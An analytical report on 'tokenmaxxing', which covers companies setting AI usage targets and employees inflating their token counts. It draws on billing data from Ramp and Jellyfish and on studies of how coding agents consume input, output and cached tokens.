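When *s* is zero, the engineer works a comfortable number of hours and has no reason not to divide them as the employer asks. If *s* is above zero, moving an hour from unmeasured work (*b*) to measured work (*a*) earns the engineer more and takes no extra effort. An engineer who cared only about the reward would stop doing unmeasured work, however small the reward was. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no reward for measured work.

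Real engineers also care about their products and their colleagues' opinion, so *b* would shrink but not fall to zero. Tokens also differ from the model because an agent can produce them with almost no effort from the engineer. Suppose Ana spends 25 hours in a week fixing bugs with an agent and uses 5 million tokens. Ben spends 15 minutes telling an agent to keep looking through the code for possible improvements, then leaves it running all week. Nobody will read what it finds. At Erdil's rate, the agent uses 700 million tokens.

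| | Ana's useful work | Ben's idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time | 25 hours | 15 minutes |
| Tokens in the week | 5 million | 700 million |
| Tokens per hour the agent runs | 200,000 | 4.2 million |
| Tokens per hour of the engineer's time | 200,000 | 2.8 billion |

Ben's agent adds to his token total 21 times as fast as Ana adds to hers for every hour it runs, and 14,000 times as fast for every hour of human effort. At her current pace, Ana would need almost three years to match his total for the week. Her total is close to the few million tokens the Times columnist used. A professional working on a large program might use ten times as much, but Ben's total would still be 14 times as large.

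Ben also has the rest of his week free for useful work, so his employer loses money on tokens but little of his attention. The harm is therefore smaller than Holmström and Milgrom's model would suggest. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis used for one of Anthropic's models, his agent costs at most $3,500, and cache discounts would lower that considerably. The Microsoft engineer who avoided the documentation is closer to the worker in the model, because that habit took time from the job.

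The type of target also affects how much AI people use. A ranking gives even heavy users a reason to use more, because someone else may overtake them, whereas a minimum gives people no reason to go beyond it unless it rises with the average. On its own, Amazon's 80% goal requires almost nothing of each developer, who can count toward it by using AI once a week. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar measure for companies that want to track adoption, such as the share of engineers who use agents on most working days. Leaving an agent running overnight would not raise that share.

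### The case for usage targets

Companies had a real problem getting staff to try AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's situation didn't sound healthy and that people who are told to use more of something will do so. But he also thought that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try anything new without an incentive. An engineer who writes code well by hand will probably be slower during the first weeks with an agent, so adoption may be slow at a company that relies on volunteers.

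Managers can also use rankings to discover methods they would never have thought to ask about. Orosz defended rankings for this reason in March, calling them "a supercheap way to learn about new and interesting ways of working". By April he saw very few rational reasons to encourage tokenmaxxing. The two opinions are compatible if a company uses the ranking to find people worth talking to, as Thawar did, and doesn't reward anyone for being on it.

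Some tokens that look wasted help people learn. When JetBrains asked technical staff what kind of value they had created with coding agents that week, 59% of the answers included "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". "I can try things that I was scared to try," one person wrote. These people were experimenting by choice, however, and building a prototype to learn something is different from building one to raise a usage figure, even if both prototypes are thrown away.

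Persistence also helps sometimes. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play an employee supervising another model's work. They told some simulated employees to keep asking for more and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a standard set of real software bugs, the two groups solved almost the same share, 48.8% and 48.2%, but the first used more than twice as many tokens. On the hardest bugs, the persistent group solved 39.8% and the group told to work cheaply solved 25.0%. A company that punished every long session would lose some of those solutions. The simulation did not test a usage target, because the models were following instructions, were not ranked, and used all their tokens on tasks that somebody wanted done.

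Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued strongly for heavy AI use. In what he called a "thought experiment", he said he would be alarmed if an engineer who earns $500,000 used less than $250,000 in tokens, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*. He compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil instead of design software. He also said he could imagine giving every Nvidia engineer a token budget worth about half of base pay, so that they could be "amplified 10 times".

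The comparison is a reasonable argument against an engineer refusing to use AI at all, but it doesn't justify the $250,000 figure. An employer can require designers to use design software without judging them by how much computing they consume. At $5 per million tokens, $250,000 a year buys about 960 million tokens a week, which Ben could use up with one and a half idle agents. He would need more agents if cache discounts applied, but running them would take no extra skill.

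Huang also has a financial interest in AI use. Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's revenue for the last fiscal year at $215.9 billion, up 65%. He may well believe what he says, but a chip supplier profits from tokens whether or not they are useful. Some of the companies that ranked their staff have a milder conflict of interest. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they were urging employees to use, and that the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic made up nearly half of Amazon's recently reported profits.

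### How much of the use was gaming

Some employees almost certainly wasted tokens on purpose. The Microsoft engineer and several people at Amazon admitted it, and Treadwell's reported remarks support their accounts. The accounts from Meta and Salesforce are weaker evidence because they mostly describe what other people did. Agarwal and colleagues fairly call the reports of inflated use anecdotal. People who think a system is absurd are also more likely to talk to a reporter about it.

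The share of Meta's tokens used by idle agents depends on how many employees ran them, and that number is missing. An agent running for 30 days at Erdil's rate uses 3 billion tokens. If 1% of Meta's 85,000 employees had each left one idle agent running for that long, those agents would have used about 4% of the company's 60.2 trillion tokens, and if 5% had, the share would be 21%. The engineers' accounts to Orosz don't show which figure is closer, or rule out a much higher or lower one.

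At JetBrains, where engineers had no target to meet, the one at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, so a lopsided ranking doesn't prove that the people at the top were cheating. Meta could learn more by randomly sampling the prompts its staff can already read and counting how many served no purpose, but it has published no such count.

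## Billing records: how fast spending grew and who did the spending

Payment records are better than stories from Meta and Amazon for checking whether other companies behaved the same way, because they include thousands of firms that never made the news.

### What engineers' AI use costs

Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, calculated monthly spending for the median AI user at each of its customers. At the median customer, that figure rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. At the 75th percentile, it rose from $10 to $170. The 16-fold rise at the median means that spending doubled about every ten weeks, which fits what the Bain consultant Jue Wang told the AP about her clients. One AI firm's bill grew much faster, from $20,000 to $1 million in seven months.

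In May, more than half of the users in Jellyfish's data still spent less than $100. The mean was $248, about 3.5 times the median, and a user at the 99th percentile spent $2,452. The lower-spending half of users therefore accounted for at most 14% of total spending, and the top 1% for at least 10%. The heaviest user's monthly bill at times exceeded $12,500, which Jellyfish gives as the monthly salary of a junior developer in the US. That rate comes to $150,000 a year, well below the $250,000 that Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to see.

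Jellyfish gives no sample size for its cost series. The company also sells a product for controlling token costs, so it benefits when customers worry about what it calls a "cost shock". But Jellyfish's average is close to the $150 to $250 per developer per month that Anthropic's documentation gives as typical for Claude Code. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes that range.

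Stanford Computer Science's *AI Spend Index* has higher numbers. Across 352 companies, the median was $356 per developer per month, the mean was $2,570, and the highest was $66,635. These appear to be company averages, which a few heavy users can pull up. The companies also volunteered their data in return for a comparison with their peers, which companies with large bills have more reason to want.

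### What companies spend per employee

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, identifies AI purchases from the receipts and invoices its customers upload. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used data from more than 70,000 American businesses. Huang and colleagues calculated from its figures that yearly AI spending per employee was $136 at the median company, about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th.

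The two higher figures are actually the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of firms that pay for AI, because Ramp (2026) defines them as the medians within the top 10% and the top 1% of those firms. A company at the 90th percentile would have spent less than $7,300. Kharazian (2026) published newer figures in November in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| AI spending per employee per month | Published by June 2026 | October 2026 | Rise |
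|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm paying for AI | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |
| Median of the top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median of the top 1% | $7,449 | about $10,200 | 37% |

Spending in the three groups grew at similar rates, so the ratios between them hardly changed. In October the top group still spent about 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. Spending rose by about $5 a month at the median firm but by about $2,750 in the top group.

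Even the median firm in the table spends more on AI than a typical Ramp customer, because Ramp leaves out companies that pay nothing for AI, which were 43% of its customers in October. If Ramp counted them, the median firm would be one that now sits around the 12th percentile of those that pay. But Ramp also misses free tools and subscriptions that employees buy with their own money.

Ramp acknowledges that its customers tend to be larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American firm, though software startups make up less than a tenth of them. An Atlanta Fed survey (2026) that did not rely on Ramp's customers found similarly uneven spending. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. The mean was $3,108, more than 15 times the median.

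Ramp's latest figures are also provisional, especially for the top 1%, which is a small group. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that this group's spending had fallen 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Fortune (2026) covered the drop as a sign of weakening demand. Ramp later raised the August figure to $8,568 as more transactions came in. That is higher than the July figure in the September report, though July's figure may also have been revised upward.

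High spending per employee doesn't always mean that employees use a lot of AI. Ramp's definition of AI spending includes rented computing power, according to TechInformed (2026), as well as tokens that a company buys to run its own product. A startup with ten employees and a popular chatbot could spend $100,000 a month answering customers' questions. Ramp would record $10,000 per employee even if none of the ten used a coding tool. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and some of them probably resemble this startup.

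### What the skew means

According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Within companies, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but chatbots that answer customers have little to do with employees competing to use tokens.

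A typical company therefore never had a tokenmaxxing surge. Its AI costs may have multiplied, but from almost nothing to roughly the price of a subscription. Surges in total token spending come mostly from a few companies, and a few engineers within them, buying far more.

Because spending is so skewed, the argument about returns mostly concerns the heaviest users. By the earlier formula, an engineer whose work is worth $15,000 a month covers an $81 token bill by getting 0.5% more done, which is less than an hour's work. The gain has to be 1.7% at Jellyfish's mean of $248, and 16% at the 99th percentile. For the median user, almost any real benefit would pay for the tokens. Gergely Orosz quotes the founder of a 700-person infrastructure company who wasn't troubled even by $2,000 a month per employee, because engineers already cost the company $200,000 to $400,000 a year in cash.

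Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast in May that the company would "probably" spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mainly for coding (Quartz, 2026). He was praising coding agents when he made this forecast, and Salesforce has not published a bill. If he is right, Salesforce will supply about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which Outlook Business (2026) put at an annual rate of more than $30 billion by April.

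At the minimums the Salesforce engineer described, $170 a month per person, it would take 147,000 people to spend $25 million a month, and Salesforce has nowhere near that many engineers. Most of the money must come from people who spend far more than the minimum, whether on useful work or not. Benioff seemed happy with the cost and expected everything to become cheaper to make, but he also wanted a routing layer to choose between frontier models and smaller ones (The Next Web, *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*, 2026). By late November, Salesforce had also set monthly token budgets of $100 to $1,000 for sales, customer success and services staff (Business of GTM, *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000*, 2026).

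### Why bills jumped when they did

Spending was growing quickly before most of the rankings existed. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Total AI spending, which includes subscriptions, quadrupled in the year to February, according to another Ramp (2026) newsletter. Shopify had a ranking in 2025 and Microsoft introduced one in January 2026, but two companies can hardly account for growth across tens of thousands of businesses. Usage targets therefore didn't start the increase, though they may have added to it at some companies.

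Better coding agents are a more likely cause. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Jellyfish noticed a sharp change in use in January. Weekly token use by a Claude Code user at the 90th percentile then rose from 50 million to 170 million. Meta's staff averaged about 165 million tokens a week during the 30 days covered by their ranking, about as many as a heavy user elsewhere.

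Token use also rose after earlier releases. When the coding tool Cursor let people run several agents at once in August 2025, Jellyfish recorded a 648% increase in tokens per user, and each later release of agent features added 25% to 50%. Timing alone doesn't prove the new features caused these increases, since companies were also buying more licenses and training their staff. But it is plausible that people give an agent longer jobs once it can finish them.

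Anthropic switched large customers to metered billing in November 2025, the month it released Opus 4.5. Under the old plan, they had paid as much as $200 a month for each user, which included a certain amount of use. The press reported the change as new in April 2026, but Gizmodo corrected its article, *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* (2026), after Anthropic said the new pricing had begun in November. Customers kept the old terms until their contracts came up for renewal, so they noticed the change later. Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm helps companies negotiate software contracts, estimated that some customers' costs could triple.

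According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, smaller customers who sign up online buy credits in advance and lose access when the credits run out. Customers who buy through Anthropic's sales team instead get an invoice at the end of each month, so a large bill can build up unless they set a spending limit. Administrators can look up the month's spending at any time, but a company used to flat fees may not have had anyone checking.

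A tripling in price would still leave most of Jellyfish's 16-fold rise unexplained. Token counts help separate use from price, because a new contract doesn't change how many tokens a task needs. Based on those counts, the heaviest users almost certainly used more, but the evidence for ordinary users is less clear. Jellyfish found that the median Claude Code user's token count stayed flat while the median user's cost across all tools rose sharply. Perhaps many people moved from cheap code-completion tools to agents, which would raise the median cost across all tools without changing the median token count among those already using Claude Code. Metered billing may also explain some of the difference.

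GitHub switched Copilot to metered billing in June, too late to affect Jellyfish's figures, which end in May. It had announced the change on 27 April, according to *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026). Until June, Copilot users who ran out of premium requests could continue with a cheaper model at no extra charge, but GitHub then removed that option. Business customers had extra credits through August, so some of them wouldn't have felt the full effect until September.

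Higher prices per token don't explain the growth. Among companies that use Ramp's software to track token spending, the average price of a million OpenAI and Anthropic tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 56 cents in late October. Between late September and late October, these companies used 37% more tokens but paid only 9% more. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did raise costs at the same listed price, because it splits the same text into more tokens than Opus 4.6. Jellyfish calculated that this raised weekly costs by about 15% for heavy users and 21% for light ones, which is far too little to explain a 16-fold rise.

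### Agents running overnight

An agent left running all week, like Ben's in the earlier example, would use a seventh of its tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card payments is almost the same, at 6.5%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

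These figures imply that nonstop agents used at most 44% of tokens in the third quarter, even if nobody started a task by hand on a Sunday. The true share is probably much lower, since some people do work on Sundays. Jellyfish found that 84% of users never run more than two agents at once, which also suggests that Ben is unusual.

But an agent that runs only on weeknights, or an engineer who wastes tokens during working hours, would look like normal use in these figures. The third quarter also began after Meta and Amazon had closed their rankings, so the Sunday share may have been higher in the spring. A few extreme users at one company would barely affect an average across Ramp's customers.

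### The dispute over scale

In a June SemiAnalysis article, Huang and colleagues asked whether widespread tokenmaxxing had ever happened. SemiAnalysis had talked with more than 50 customers of AI companies, some at a conference held by the data company Databricks. Huang and colleagues called the reported reactions at Meta and Uber "overstated" and blamed poor incentives that they hadn't found elsewhere. They estimated that Meta, the most notorious case, supplied only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, and that many technology-minded Fortune 500 companies spent well under $2,000 per employee a year.

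Press reports described a much broader problem. *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, which summarizes several of them, lists Uber's budget overrun, a similar report about the software company ServiceNow, Microsoft's canceled Claude Code licenses and the anonymous consultant's $500 million client. In Ramp's own data, the biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. A company with such volatile costs will struggle to keep to an annual budget even if its engineers waste nothing.

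The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can go far over budget without spending a lot. A company that planned for $10 per engineer and paid $80 has spent eight times its budget, but the extra $70 is small next to a salary. Overruns could therefore be common even if heavy spending was rare. The billing records support Huang and colleagues on heavy spending, and the worries UBS and EY found among executives suggest that the press was right about budgets.

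Huang and colleagues' claim that other companies had better incentives is weaker. Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce all had rankings or minimums, and employees at each described waste. People speaking to an analyst on behalf of their employer are also less likely to admit waste than engineers speaking anonymously to a reporter. Huang and colleagues don't deny the waste at Meta and Uber, and they blame those companies' troubles on "poor incentives and lax oversight".

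But press accounts may have exaggerated the cost of that waste. Orosz valued the 60.2 trillion tokens Meta used in 30 days at $900 million, based on list prices. SemiAnalysis also used list prices, and its estimate of at least $50,000 a year per employee comes to about $350 million a month. Meta's tokens would have cost $69 million at the $1.15 per million that Ramp's customers were paying in March. Meta's price isn't public, but Ramp's figure comes from real bills, which include the discount for cache reads. If Meta paid a similar price, its tokens cost less than a tenth of Orosz's valuation.

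SemiAnalysis has a stake in the argument. It sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, called the Tokenomics Model, and its article promotes them while assuring readers that AI budgets for the second half of 2026 faced no material risk. Ramp sells software for controlling AI spending, so it has the opposite incentive. The two firms also interpret the same skewed distribution differently. Huang and colleagues think the low median leaves plenty of room for growth, whereas Kharazian considers it a risk that so much revenue depends on so few similar companies.

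Huang and colleagues also expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's API sales to keep growing at the current monthly rate for the foreseeable future. In October, token spending by Ramp's customers rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Total AI spending reached a new peak but grew only 1.65% that month, and engineering teams were spending less than they had in the summer.

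## Measurements of how AI agents use tokens

An invoice shows what a company paid for tokens, but not why its agents used so many. Researchers have studied this by running agents on the same task repeatedly and by collecting the logs that coding agents keep on developers' computers.

### Four kinds of token

Providers sell four kinds of token at different prices. Besides input, output and cache reads, they charge for cache writes, which store a piece of context so that the model can reread it at the lower price. The ordinary input price applies only to text that doesn't go through the cache. Jellyfish gives these prices for Anthropic's Opus models in the first half of 2026:

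| Kind of token | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Output | $25.00 |
| Cache write (kept for five minutes) | $6.25 |
| Input | $5.00 |
| Cache read | $0.50 |

The bill is the sum of what each kind of token costs, which is the number used times the price per token. Writing text to the cache costs a quarter more than ordinary input, but the first time the model rereads the text, it saves more than that extra cost. In Jellyfish's example, an agent stores 40,000 tokens of instructions and files for 25 cents, then rereads them at each later turn for 2 cents instead of the 20 cents it would cost without the cache.

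A million tokens can therefore cost anything from 50 cents to $25. Without knowing the mix, one can't turn a token count into dollars.

### Why long tasks cost so much

An agent sends the model its whole context at every step. If it starts with C tokens and adds d tokens per step, then over n steps it sends

nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

The first term covers the starting context, which the agent sends n times. The second covers the text it adds at each step. The agent resends text from the first step at all n − 1 later steps, text from the second at n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 resends.

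Suppose C is 40,000 and d is 2,000. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for their daily work. In steps where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, so 2,000 is a realistic value for d.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 4.45 million | 13.9 million |
| Cost without caching | $22.25 | $69.50 |
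| Cost with caching | $3.02 | $8.32 |

An agent that takes twice as many steps sends 3.1 times as many tokens. With caching, the agent in the 50-step task writes 138,000 tokens to the cache for 86 cents and reads the other 4.31 million from it for $2.16. These prices exclude the model's output. The developers' agents produced about 520 output tokens per step. At 500 per step, output would add 63 cents to the 50-step task, for a total of $3.64.

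The formula stops working when the context approaches the model's limit. The agent then replaces the record with a summary and adds to that. Zhu and colleagues saw this in about a tenth of sessions.

Caching also depends on timing, because the cheaper kind of cache expires five minutes after its last use. By the end of the 50-step task, the context is 138,000 tokens long and costs 7 cents to reread. If the engineer takes ten minutes to reply, the agent has to store the context again for 86 cents, which raises the task's $3.02 cost by about a quarter. Zhu and colleagues estimated that pauses like this accounted for at most 13% of the developers' costs. Tokens tend to be cheaper when an agent runs unsupervised, because it doesn't have to wait while an engineer reads the results and thinks about them.

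exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a post from a company that makes a coding agent, follows a routine programming job that cost $12.93. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The size of the context matters as much as the number of steps. Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, priced a 100-step run on Opus 5 with an average context of about 330,000 tokens. The cache reads alone came to $16.31, more than twice what they cost in the 100-step example above.

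One way to reduce the cost is to start new conversations more often. With caching, two separate 50-step tasks cost $6.04 and one 100-step task costs $8.32, so splitting the work saves money if telling the second agent what the first one learned costs less than $2.28. Cutting steps also saves money, but exe.dev points out that an agent uses those steps to run tests and read the results, and is more likely to go wrong if it checks its work less often.

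Anthropic has since cut the price of rereading. By early December, its *Pricing* page listed cache reads at 20 cents per million tokens for both Opus 5.5 and the more capable Fable 5.2. With output included, the 50-step task would cost $2.05 on Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2 it would cost $3.24, less than the $3.64 on the older Opus, even though Fable's input and output prices are 60% higher. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which they may not. But a finance department that compares only the advertised input and output prices could easily pick the model that costs more for the task.

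### The same task at different prices

Nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects token use. The study tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs with tests that check each repair. Each model tried to fix each bug four times without human help, for a total of 16,000 runs.

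On average, fixing a bug took 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding puzzle. The paper's abstract rounds both to 1,000. Most of the extra tokens were input. Because agents resend the context at each step, input grows with the square of the number of steps, which is much slower than the exponential growth Bai and colleagues describe. They also found a far higher ratio of input to output in agents than in chat. Among the developers Zhu and colleagues studied, agents took in 294 tokens for each one they produced.

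These multiples are weak evidence of waste, because a person who uses a chat instead of an agent still has to fix the bug themselves.

When the same model worked on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. The typical figure is more useful for budgeting, because an engineer who gives an agent dozens of tasks a month will have both cheap and expensive runs. This random variation can therefore explain very little of the 71-fold gap between heavy and light users at JetBrains.

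Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. They also used more on the 230 problems that every model solved, so harder problems don't fully explain the difference. This is good evidence of inefficiency, though a model that uses more tokens doesn't always cost more, because its price per token may be lower.

Spending more on a problem rarely helped. Bai and colleagues ranked each set of four runs by cost and found that the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Agents seem to be bad at noticing that they are stuck, and some models are much worse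 at it than others.

A run may be expensive because the agent got stuck, but some stuck agents recover, so a company that cut off every expensive run would lose some that might have succeeded. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, persistence helped on the hardest bugs.

A manager can't easily tell from the task whether the token count was reasonable. Software developers estimated how long a person would take to fix each bug. Of the bugs estimated at over an hour, 11% took an agent fewer tokens than the average bug estimated at under 15 minutes. About 7% of the bugs estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug estimated at over an hour.

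The agents were no better at predicting token use. Before each task, Bai and colleagues had the agent inspect the code and estimate how many tokens it would use. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, so the estimates accounted for at most 15% of the variation, and all the models tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair. If neither a developer nor the agent can predict what a single task will cost, it isn't surprising that companies with little experience of agents set budgets that were too small.

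These models were no longer the newest by the end of 2026, but newer ones use tokens in similar ways. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test in which agents program the rules of video games, Claude Opus 5 averaged 52.5 steps per task, close to the 50-step example, and 5.4 million input tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, working through Codex, averaged 9.3 steps and about a tenth as many tokens.

### Do vague instructions waste tokens?

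*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) compares good and bad instructions, which Sivulka's essay does not. The experiment used one model, Kimi K3, and five bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with 12 versions of the instructions for each bug. The fullest version had eight sections, including a description of the problem, examples of correct behavior and a list of requirements. Others left out one or more sections, and the barest kept only a heading and a short account of what the user needed. Each version ran 15 times at each of three settings for how long the model reasons, for a total of 2,700 runs.

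Cutting the instructions to the barest version raised the cost by 29.7% on average. The increase ranged from 13% to 115% across the five bugs. Because there were only five, the average is uncertain, and Smékal gives a 90% range of 5% to 59%.

Sivulka is therefore probably right that vague instructions cost money, but better ones would save much less than the 80% of tokens that he says do nothing. If poor instructions add 29.7% to a bill, better ones would save 23% of it, or 53% on the most sensitive bug. One version of the instructions did cost 81% to 95% less than the full instructions, but it gave the agent the finished repair to apply, so whoever wrote it would already have had to solve the problem.

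Long, carefully organized instructions weren't necessary. Leaving out the requirements or the list of unusual cases made no measurable difference, while leaving out the examples of correct behavior added 7% to the number of steps. Another version of the instructions contained only the output of a failed test. At the lowest reasoning setting, it was the cheapest realistic version for four of the five bugs. An agent seems to need an exact description of what must work, and the output of a failed test can provide that better than a page of prose.

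The reasoning setting affected cost much more than the instructions did. A run cost about 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest. The instructions made a smaller percentage difference when the model reasoned more, presumably because the model inferred what they left out.

This was a weak test of Sivulka's theory, though, because the repair loops he worries about couldn't have cost much. Kimi K3 solved four of the five bugs at least 98% of the time, however little information it was given, and Smékal stopped any run that reached $4 or 120 steps. Office work also includes requests far vaguer than a description of a known bug, and often has no test the agent can use to check whether it has finished.

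An earlier limit of 60 steps was too strict. It stopped 112 runs, and runs with sparse instructions hit it more often. When Smékal repeated the stopped runs with a limit of 120 steps, 108 succeeded.

Better instructions didn't make costs more predictable, since identical runs varied just as much with the full instructions as with the barest. After one trial run costing 11 cents, Smékal could predict the cost of the same task under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. For work that a company does repeatedly, a trial run is a much better guide to cost than the agent's own estimate.

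### What agents read and write at work

Across the engineers in Jellyfish's data, cache reads made up 96% of tokens and output made up 0.4%. Output was a larger share of spending, at 16%, while cache reads and writes made up 83%.

The 50-step example has almost the same proportions, even though it contains no pointless work. With 500 tokens of output per step, 96% of its tokens are cache reads and 0.6% are output, and output makes up 17% of the cost. An agent doing useful work can therefore reread this much, so the small share of tokens that are code isn't in itself evidence of enormous waste. Jellyfish describes cache reads as the agent loading the company's code, but in the example more than half of the tokens come from the record of the agent's own earlier steps, including the files it opened.

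Some of the rereading is avoidable, but avoiding it cuts the bill by a smaller percentage than it cuts the number of tokens. If a company with this mix of tokens eliminated 80% of them, all cache reads, its bill at Opus prices would fall by about half.

The mix varies with the model and the work. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) tracked one developer at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron, who used 15.3 billion tokens in 28 days with Claude Code. In the table, the cost share for *GameLogicBench* assumes the older Opus prices.

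| | Cache reads, share of tokens | Output, share of tokens | Output, share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (one developer) | 99% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Zhu and colleagues (43 developers) | 95% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Jellyfish (customers' engineers) | 96% | 0.4% | 16% |
| *GameLogicBench* (Claude Opus 5) | 94% | 1.4% | 30% |
| Smékal (Kimi K3) | 94% | 2.7% | 51% |

Cache reads account for most of the tokens in every measurement, but output's share of the cost ranges from almost nothing to half. Output made up more of the cost in Smékal's measurements because the tasks were short and the model often reasoned at length. Kimi K3's different prices also affected the share. A company with a similar bill would save little by trimming the context and more by choosing a lower reasoning setting, whereas the opposite was true at Pegatron.

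Pegatron's developer then switched for another 28 days to a model that ran on the company's own hardware, and produced about the same amount of code with 0.9 billion tokens, a seventeenth as many. Because of caching, the Claude tokens had cost only 57 cents per million, compared with $2.83 per million for the company's own model. In total, the Claude tokens cost about $8,700 and the others about $2,600. Token counts alone would therefore have overstated the difference in cost, and prices per token alone would have made Claude look cheaper. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two models, because the work differed, and 75% of the developer's code changes in the second period were repairs, up from 46%.

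Developers' own costs were as uneven as the spending in the billing records. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median session cost 61 cents at list prices and the mean was $9.70. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each and accounted for at least 18% of the total cost.

The size of a token can change, as it did with Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model's new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. Jellyfish found that Opus 4.7 cost 40% more on a matched workload.

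Companies' bills rose by less. Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* followed about 17,000 Claude Code users who changed models and found an average increase of 17%, after allowing for differences in their work. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found increases of 12% to 27% on all but short prompts among users of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Jellyfish suggests that the tokenizer mainly increases input tokens, so it matters less when the model uses more of its tokens for reasoning. Opus 4.7 may also need fewer steps for some jobs. The 17% is the better guide to what companies paid, but in a ranking by tokens, some engineers would have appeared to use AI more just because they changed models.

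### What Meta's tokens might have cost

Gergely Orosz valued Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens at $900 million, or about $15 per million tokens. He didn't explain the price, but it is halfway between Opus's input and output prices, which would be the right average for an agent that used equal numbers of input and output tokens. He thought Meta might still have paid $100 million or more after discounts.

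Meta hasn't published its mix of tokens or its prices, so any estimate of its spending is only an illustration. If its mix matched Jellyfish's data, a million tokens would include 960,000 cache reads, which cost 48 cents at Opus prices, and 4,000 output tokens, which cost 10 cents. The remaining 36,000 would cost 23 cents if they were all cache writes. The total would be 81 cents per million tokens, or roughly $50 million for Meta's 30 days. Estimates based on other records are similar.

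| Price taken from | Per million tokens | Meta's 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Orosz | $15.00 | $900 million |
| Ramp's customers, March 2026 | $1.15 | $69 million |
| Jellyfish's mix at Opus prices | $0.81 | $48 million |
| Zhu and colleagues | $0.73 | $44 million |
| Peng and colleagues | $0.57 | $34 million |

All of this assumes that Meta's ranking counted cache reads, which it almost certainly did. The ranking had a title for "Cache Wizards". If it had left cache reads out, the full total would be about 25 times as large and would cost $1.2 billion at list prices, even more than Orosz thought. The average Meta employee, including people who never write code, would then have used nearly 18 billion tokens in a month, more than the Pegatron developer, who worked intensively with an agent.

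At $15 per million tokens, the average Meta employee's use cost about $10,600 a month, and an employee whose work is worth $15,000 a month would have to get 71% more done to cover it. At 81 cents per million, the same use cost about $570 a month, and a 4% gain would be enough.

The heaviest user's 281 billion tokens would have cost about $226,000 at 81 cents per million, or 18 months of a junior developer's salary. Even if all of them had been cache reads, they would have cost $140,000.

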